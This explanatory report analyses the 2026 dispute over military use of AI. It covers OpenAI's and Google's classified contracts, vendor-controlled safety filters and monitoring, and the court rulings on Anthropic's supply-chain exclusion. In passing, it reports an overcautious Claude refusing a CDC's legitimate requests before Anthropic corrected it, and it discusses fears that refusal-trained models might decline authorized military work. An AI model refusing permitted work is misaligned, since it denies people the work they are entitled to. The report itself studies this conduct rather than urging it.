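OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models must stay within those standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published clauses offer little support for this. Only one gives a date, citing the autonomous weapons directive of January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing. The sentence that limits the use of weapons refers to what "Department policy requires" without giving a date, so the Pentagon could reasonably argue that it means whatever its policy requires at the time.

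Lawyers and technologists noticed the problem at once. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) drew attention to the phrase "consistent with applicable law" within days of the phrase's publication. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question in OpenAI's favor, but even then they would only preserve the 2023 directive, which lets the military use autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

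OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. It would first have to find out about the breach and be confident that its reading of the contract was right.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main answer to critics is that it has safeguards beyond the contract. It says it supplies its models only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" that it controls, including filters it runs and updates. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. According to OpenAI, these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

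If that is accurate, OpenAI has far more control over its models on classified networks than Anthropic had over Claude. It might be able to detect and block the million profiles, though it might also interrupt a legitimate operation.

Contract documents confirm part of OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages that the news site obtained by suing the Pentagon. Under an amendment dated February 27, OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and may go to its combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. But the documents describe their job as helping government staff use the system. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so the public can't tell whether the engineers see users' requests or can stop them.

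OpenAI goes too far when it argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. A weapon with a working connection could still use a cloud model, and so could software that assigns drones to targets.

The released documents also started a dispute over how often OpenAI's models should refuse military requests. One version of the contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the phrase before signing. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

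OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the reversal is odd because The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and none of the documents was marked as a draft. The lawyer promised to provide the correct version but didn't say when. The corresponding part of the February 27 amendment is blacked out, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI accepted the phrase. Either way, OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

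### OpenAI's July principles

On July 8 OpenAI published national security principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the process and gave his independent judgment. The company says its February restrictions are consistent with the new principles.

That is true of the contract's weapons clause, but harder to reconcile with the simple promise not to direct autonomous weapons. In the principles, OpenAI refuses to support the use of force "without appropriate human judgment", but says this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. The commander with the tank-hunting drone has made these decisions, so OpenAI could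 support the mission, whereas Anthropic's restriction would require someone to decide on each tank.

The principles are broader on surveillance in one respect, because they protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the Brazilian student. But they define mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so they could permit a large program that officials have authorized and put some limits on. They also prohibit using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

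OpenAI also concedes that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. In February it had said it could verify for itself that the Pentagon respected its red lines. Both statements could be true if OpenAI can monitor some deployments better than others, but a classified military network is clearly a highly sensitive setting.

OpenAI plans to build a record of its decisions on particular projects, similar to court precedents. It promises to share these decisions with its staff, subject to secrecy rules, but not with the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative, started in August, to help government oversight bodies develop expertise in AI. These bodies might be able to check classified uses that OpenAI's customers and the press will never see.

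### Google's classified agreement

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27 to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Google hasn't published the terms. Most of what is known about them comes from The Information, which relied on an unnamed source.

According to that source, the two sides agreed that Gemini isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*). The wording doesn't make clear whether the last phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Gemini could be used for domestic mass surveillance as long as officials supervised it properly. For weapons, "appropriate" gives the Pentagon about as much discretion as its own directive does.

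Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). This difference may matter more than any in the stated limits. Google has no veto over lawful operations, and if the Pentagon can also have Google's filters loosened, the company has few ways left to enforce its limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

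A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus" that AI should not be used for these purposes "without appropriate human oversight". Google still turns down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Turning down such work does not give Google control over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

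### The other companies

On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with SpaceX (xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In its announcement, the Pentagon said the companies would provide their technology "for lawful operational use" and mentioned no restrictions.

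The eight companies sell different things, so their terms may differ. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and Nvidia is best known for chips. Reflection is a startup that had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren. In her letter, she asked for all eight contracts by July 20 and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the phrase about lawful use.

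In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release its classified agreements with the other developers the publication had asked about. The Intercept did obtain the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. All four agreed to brief the Pentagon on new models, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of future AI. In return, they could receive sensitive briefings on military missions and plans.

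The four agreements also mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the red lines Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase is too vague to prove that either company was inconsistent, since it could describe a drone that carries supplies. But it shows that Anthropic, too, had agreed to work more closely with the military than its public announcements suggested.

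### How employees responded

During the standoff, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10 the letter had nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini.

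Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". On March 9, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness.

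Google's employees tried again in April, when more than 560 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They published it on April 27, the same day Google amended its contract.

OpenAI changed its terms within days, but the reports attribute this to a broad public backlash, so it isn't clear how much its own staff contributed. The letters had no visible effect at Google. Nearly 900 people signed across the two companies, far fewer than the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter at Google alone in 2018.

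### Did OpenAI get terms that Anthropic was refused?

OpenAI probably did not get the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted. It accepted military use for "all lawful purposes" and a weapons clause that depends on the Pentagon's own policy, while Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold regardless of that policy. A source familiar with the talks told The Verge that OpenAI's deal was much softer than the one Anthropic was seeking. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't agree to them.

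Anthropic has a better case on surveillance. The Pentagon had told Anthropic that it would accept no limits beyond those in US law. A few days after the ban, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI on wording about purchased data that seems stricter than the law. OpenAI says the Pentagon also let it keep control of its own filters, after objecting that Anthropic might interfere with operations.

The Pentagon may have been ready to give Anthropic similar wording by then. Michael had just settled the new surveillance language with OpenAI when he told Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close". But Hegseth had already signed the designations, so an offer then wouldn't show that Anthropic could have had the same terms before the ban. Warren asked Hegseth whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, which the drafts each company saw would show.

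The table compares the terms for classified work, as far as the companies, the Pentagon and the press have described them.

| Developer | Wording on lawful use | Stated limits | Means of enforcement | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data; no directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | Contract, cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI says it controls, cleared engineers | Extracts chosen by OpenAI; a heavily redacted amendment |
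| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", according to press reports | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to press reports | Reportedly no veto; Google adjusts safety settings at the government's request | Google's statements and a redacted 2025 prototype agreement; classified terms unpublished |
| xAI (SpaceX) | "All lawful use", according to Axios | None announced | None described | A redacted 2025 prototype agreement; classified terms unpublished |
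| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's announcement | None in the announcement | None described | The Pentagon's announcement; contracts unpublished |

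## Why did a federal court in California rule the ban unlawful?

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27, 2026, that the government had banned Anthropic to punish it for its public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252, the procurement law behind one of his two designations. Congress wrote that law to deal with saboteurs, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic was one.

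The case covered three actions: Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's announced ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. Anthropic sued 18 federal agencies and offices, but not Trump.

### The March injunction

Anthropic first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a disputed action until the court can decide the case. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), the government's lawyers said at the March 24 hearing that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because it had tried to restrict the military's use of Claude, not because it had disagreed in public. Lin told them her first impression was the opposite.

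Lin granted the injunction two days later. At that stage Anthropic only had to show that it would probably win and that it needed protection in the meantime. Lin wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (quoted in Duncan, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk*). She delayed the order for a week so that the government could seek an emergency stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed but never asked for the stay, so the injunction took effect.

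The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon.

In June both sides asked for summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. The government had to file the documents behind its decision, and it had few. Michael's four-page memorandum contained all of its reasoning. The only supporting document from before Hegseth's announcement was a contractor's "due diligence" report dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon described. The government also did little to contradict Anthropic's witnesses, which is largely why she could decide the case without a trial.

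Anthropic won three of its five claims in full and a fourth in part, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

| Claim | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The government retaliated for speech (First Amendment) | All three actions | Anthropic won |
| The government gave no notice or chance to respond (Fifth Amendment) | All three actions | Anthropic won |
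| Hegseth exceeded his authority and acted without good reasons (Administrative Procedure Act) | His announcement and the designation | Anthropic won |
| Agencies had no lawful basis for cutting ties (Administrative Procedure Act) | The agencies' own orders | Anthropic won against nine agencies and lost against the others |
| Trump exceeded his powers | His order to the agencies | Anthropic lost |

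### A law against saboteurs

In 2010, Congress worried that suppliers in the worldwide computer industry could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into equipment the military bought. It passed what became section 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from sensitive systems, such as those that run weapons, carry orders or process intelligence.

The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." one of these systems to spy on it or stop it from working properly. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms would give the company "an operational veto".

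Lin disagreed. She wrote that the definition is about "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The word "adversary" narrows the law further, because a supplier can be stubborn without being an enemy. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The judge left open the possibility that an American company could be an adversary. One that secretly worked for a foreign government could presumably qualify. But the Pentagon would need a concrete reason to expect sabotage, and it had only Anthropic's refusal, the company's criticism in the press and one executive's question about an operation.

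The government replied that judges should defer to the Pentagon, whose job is to predict such risks. Courts usually do, partly because officials may know things they can't reveal. But the government had filed its entire record in public, so Lin had no secret evidence to defer to.

The difficulty of inspecting AI models also didn't support the government's case, because it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Lin wrote that if distrust were enough, the secretary could use the law against any supplier he found too arrogant, and the law's limits would mean nothing.

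The wording of section 3252 helps explain why Anthropic won in California but lost in Washington. The D.C. Circuit relied on FASCSA's definition, which is broader than section 3252's and covers tampering by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

### The steps Hegseth skipped

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Before doing so, he must consult procurement officials, find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and tell Congress which measures he considered and why they wouldn't work.

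Hegseth wrote that no lesser measures were available, but Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered one. The six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees did not contain the required discussion.

The obvious less severe option was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government told the court that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary rules already prevent contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has barred. Her answer is incomplete because the rule she cites exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include an ordinary Claude license. But Hegseth was supposed to consider such problems before he signed the designation, and his lawyers could not supply the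 missing reasoning afterward.

The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that a 2025 reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. An intelligence official might have reached the same conclusion, but would not have been assessing a company he was negotiating with.

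The government called these errors harmless and said nobody could doubt Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that he might have changed his mind with better information.

Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for decisions that lack a reasoned basis. Hegseth had signed it only two business days after announcing what the decision would be. The government cited a Supreme Court decision that allowed officials to begin with a preferred outcome, but Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The Pentagon had also changed its explanation during the lawsuit, dropping the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. She concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext.

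The legality of Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military suppliers was much easier to decide. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban and asked Lin to assume that he couldn't have meant it literally. She refused, because he had said it was effective immediately, he had never withdrawn it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

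Other agencies said dropping Claude had been "internal IT housekeeping". Lin ruled against those that had clearly made a final decision because of Trump's post, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. She ruled in favor of five agencies that had taken only interim steps, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and four that had apparently done nothing.

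### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from government punishment for what they say. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had not spoken.

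The government's best argument was that a negotiating position isn't speech. Anthropic had refused to sell its product on certain terms, which is a business decision. If suppliers could turn a contract dispute into a constitutional case just by giving an interview about it, agencies would find it hard to drop any of them.

Lin answered that people can say things of great public importance in the middle of a negotiation. She relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision about public employees' unions, whose bargaining over pay and benefits also affects public spending. Amodei had written and spoken about how far any government should go in using AI, and the contract was one example. Lin's ruling protects what he said about the two restrictions, but it doesn't give Anthropic a right to have them in a contract.

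The government did not dispute that the ban would discourage people from speaking. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI said the ban would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

Lin cited the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed this among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials rarely write down that criticism influenced a decision, which makes the memorandum strong evidence of motive.

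The timing also counted against the government. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal and before the formal process began. Lin thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make a public example of the company.

One of Judge Lin's inferences is more doubtful. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Lin took this to mean public pressure because the private emails had been polite. But Trump also wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract. The posts show anger about both the contract terms and Anthropic's public criticism.

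### Would the government have done it anyway?

When officials have mixed motives, the case depends on what they would have done without the speech. Suppose a city cancels a caterer's contract a week after she criticizes the mayor in the local newspaper. Her kitchen has also just failed a health inspection. The city must prove that it would have canceled because of the inspection, not just that it could have. If the city also orders every restaurant in town to stop dealing with her, the inspection becomes a much less convincing explanation.

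The Pentagon said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. It pointed out that Amodei had warned about AI for years without penalty, and that the ban came only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" clause.

Lin reasoned that the Pentagon evidently hadn't considered the restrictions dangerous in themselves, because it had accepted them for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic a security clearance. The government had also told her that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by signing it.

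Her second answer is weaker, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic exactly that way out in his February ultimatum. The company's refusal clearly helped trigger the designation. The D.C. Circuit later found that this refusal, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had prompted the FASCSA designation.

The refusal could explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not the scale of the response. It is a poor explanation for why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company selling boots to the Army couldn't use it. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the two social media posts and more debatable for the narrower designation.

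Lin also considered the government's later behavior inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it first offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model. This behavior is weaker evidence than Michael's "very close" email of March 4, because the injunction was already in force by then and different officials may have judged that the benefits of Mythos outweighed the risk.

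The government argued for a more lenient test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a schoolteacher, which weighs the speaker's rights against the government's needs as an employer or customer. Lin held that the test didn't apply, because a customer can end a contract but can't order unrelated companies to join a boycott. She added that the government would have lost under that test anyway. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

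### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair process before it takes away something the law protects. No company has a right to be given federal contracts, but Lin found that Anthropic had lost its right to compete for them and had suffered serious damage to its reputation, which together were enough to require a fair process. She compared the ban to a law the Supreme Court considered in 1971 that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor.

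In a more recent case that was even closer to Anthropic's, the D.C. Circuit held on August 18 that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin saw no good reason to treat Anthropic differently.

The government argued that the ban couldn't have harmed Anthropic's reputation much, since the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin answered that the growth came while her injunction was protecting the company. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, and the government offered no figures to contradict this.

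The judge thought a chance to respond could have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The government said the company could ask for reconsideration afterward, or sue. Hearing from a company only afterward is acceptable in an emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. But the Pentagon's remaining worry was about future versions of Claude, and it decides when to install those, so it had time to write to Anthropic and wait for an answer.

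### The claim that failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized it. Anthropic wanted Lin to treat Trump's order the same way.

The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned four contracting laws as examples but was not suing under any of them. It also hadn't shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own to direct the agencies. Lin rejected the claim for these reasons but did not decide that he had that authority.

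The loss had little effect on Anthropic, because the judge relied on other grounds to block the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It could matter more to another supplier. If a president ordered a similar ban and cited only security, without insulting the company or mentioning its opinions, the supplier would have a much harder time proving retaliation.

### What the Pentagon may still do

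Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Any one of three grounds (speech, due process or the misuse of the statute) would have justified these orders, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government asked her to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes, as the D.C. Circuit had done in Hesai's case. She refused because the mistakes were not just procedural, as Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. She also refused to delay the new order for a week, because the agencies had complied with the March injunction for five months and hadn't identified any harm from it.

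The Pentagon can still lawfully stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted. It doesn't have to accept Anthropic's restrictions or explain to a court why it prefers a company without any. Hegseth could have done this in February, and Anthropic would have had little to sue over. If he had dropped the company only to silence it, Anthropic could still have sued, but probably under the more lenient test.

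### Appeals

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). Later that month it asked the court to wait for the Washington case. Anthropic agreed, and the judges put the appeal on hold. The government must tell the court how it wants to proceed within 21 days after the Washington case ends. Anthropic's request for a rehearing has kept that case open.

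That appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, which the August judgment has replaced. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to contest the final ruling too, but it isn't clear whether it has appealed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed only the April appeal in a summary dated October 19, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* described no further action in the California case that month. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which would be until October 26, so it may have appealed after those accounts were published. No appeals court appears to have ruled on Lin's judgment, and in mid-November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described it as a clear win for Anthropic.

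## Why did the appeals court in Washington uphold the exclusion?

On September 25, 2026, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges who heard the case upheld Hegseth's FASCSA designation because they read FASCSA as a law about what a supplier does to its product, regardless of the supplier's motives. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and the judges ruled that the Pentagon could treat this as a supply-chain risk. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motives a month earlier.

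### What FASCSA allows

The head of a federal agency can use FASCSA to keep a supplier's information technology out of the agency's contracts and the subcontracts under them. As the D.C. Circuit explains, the agency head must first find in writing that national security requires this step to reduce a supply-chain risk, and that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. Before deciding, the agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond.

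An exception lets the agency head act before giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". The agency head must then provide both "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth relied on this exception in March.

FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the possibility that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design, operation or another stage of its life. The definition applies only if the person does this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it.

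Most of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The word can mean dishonest tampering, as when someone manipulates a vote count, or just skillful handling, as when a doctor manipulates a stiff joint. Anthropic's published safety training fits the definition easily if Congress meant skillful handling, but is hard to fit into it if Congress meant tampering.

### The wartime refusal of a stay

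On March 11 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, an order suspending the exclusion until the judges could decide whether it was lawful. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. They said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which earlier rulings gave little guidance. The judges left those questions for later and compared the harm to each side.

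The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, perhaps a great deal if other agencies also dropped Claude. But they noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the company was now second in the app store. They described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

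The judges gave more weight to the war. They wrote that a stay would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for updates, but the two had disagreed about the use of Claude in military operations, and Amodei had called some of the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies". The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained important AI technology in wartime.

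This probably overstates what a stay would have required. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and the Pentagon itself planned to keep using it for up to six months. A stay would have affected contractors more, since they could have kept using Claude in military work until the Pentagon found another way to stop them. That would still have burdened the Pentagon, as the judges mentioned, but less than forcing it to keep a supplier it distrusts during a war.

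The refusal left the FASCSA exclusion in force even though Judge Lin had blocked the parallel designation in March. But the judges scheduled the case quickly and told both sides to address whether the court could hear it and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

### The hearing and the Pentagon's second decision

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government.

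Henderson disagreed sharply. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and asked Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, whether she had missed evidence that the company was a bad actor. Dunbar said she had not. He added that Anthropic could win even if FASCSA were read somewhat more broadly to cover reckless suppliers that accidentally created a risk of sabotage, because Hegseth had not accused the company of that either.

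Two days later the judges asked for more written argument. Meanwhile the Pentagon had been reconsidering the exclusion, and it reaffirmed it on June 3. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that Anthropic challenged the new decision as a precaution. The court combined the two cases.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former defense secretary Leon Panetta and another from 149 former judges. The one brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

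### How Katsas read the law

Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that Congress passed FASCSA to guard against "nation states and other bad actors", not against an American company with no ties to a foreign enemy. Katsas replied that the law applies to "any person". Section 3252 applies only to "an adversary", a word Congress had used in 2010 and could have used again in FASCSA in 2018.

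Anthropic also argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" imply bad intent throughout the definition, so "manipulate" must involve it too. Katsas rejected this argument as well. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes him as defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which mentions a motive. FASCSA's wording gives him some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

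Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude during training. Under the definitions above, training arranges how the model works, and a refusal denies the user something the model could otherwise do. Katsas therefore called manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty" and not just a risk, according to RedState.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would train a future Claude to refuse military work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. It was not objecting to Claude's refusal to help build a nerve agent. Katsas found the fear reasonable because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A defense system that depended on Claude might then "fail to engage".

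Anthropic says publicly that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. There is much less evidence for the prediction that it would use training to enforce the two restrictions against the Pentagon. The majority cited Claude's past refusals of government requests. In the best documented case, Claude was overcautious with the CDC and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, so the company was not using the refusal to control its customer.

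The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Lin couldn't tell from the government's records what the company's executive had asked about that operation. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept the Pentagon's account because it believed judges owe "more deference" to the department on "assessments of national security". If Katsas and Rao had demanded as much proof as Lin did, the government might well have lost on this point.

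Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the ruling "completely validates the Department's position", according to the Associated Press. The majority upheld the exclusion but did not endorse Hegseth's accusation of "betrayal" by Anthropic. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought the company's intentions were irrelevant.

### One refusal under both laws

Suppose an American company sells the Navy a model for reading documents. The company tells customers in the manual that it trained the model not to guess anyone's religion. A Navy intelligence office asks the model to guess the religions of 5,000 foreign sailors. The request is lawful and the contract allows it, but the model declines.

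| Question | FASCSA, as the D.C. Circuit reads it | Section 3252, as the California court reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Can this company pose a supply-chain risk? | Yes, because "any person" can | No, because nothing suggests it is an "adversary" |
| Does the training count? | Yes, because it controls how the model works | No, because it isn't sabotage or subversion |
| Does the refusal count? | Yes, because it denies the Navy a function | Not without a hostile act behind it |
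| Does it help that the company was open about the training? | No | Yes, because the law is about covert acts |
| Could the Pentagon call the company a supply-chain risk? | Yes | No |

If the company hid the training because its owner secretly worked for the sailors' government, both laws would apply, and Anthropic's reading of FASCSA would also allow the exclusion. The courts' readings differ only for a supplier that is neither hostile nor deceptive.

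Under FASCSA, the Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. This should be difficult in the Navy's case, because the office could use another model for this one task. But the majority made that finding easier for agencies to defend. According to the National Law Review, the judges accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" because reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. An agency could give the same reason for excluding almost any supplier whose software it uses widely.

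Anthropic had argued that ending its contracts in the ordinary way would have done less harm, because it wouldn't have labeled the company a threat to national security. The judges doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. They also thought that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatizing. But that would be true only if the Pentagon had announced those reasons, and agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience without accusing the supplier of anything.

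### How far does the ruling reach?

Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of FASCSA also covers Anthropic's competitors. It may fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI says it controls the filters on its classified service and could therefore block a request during an operation.

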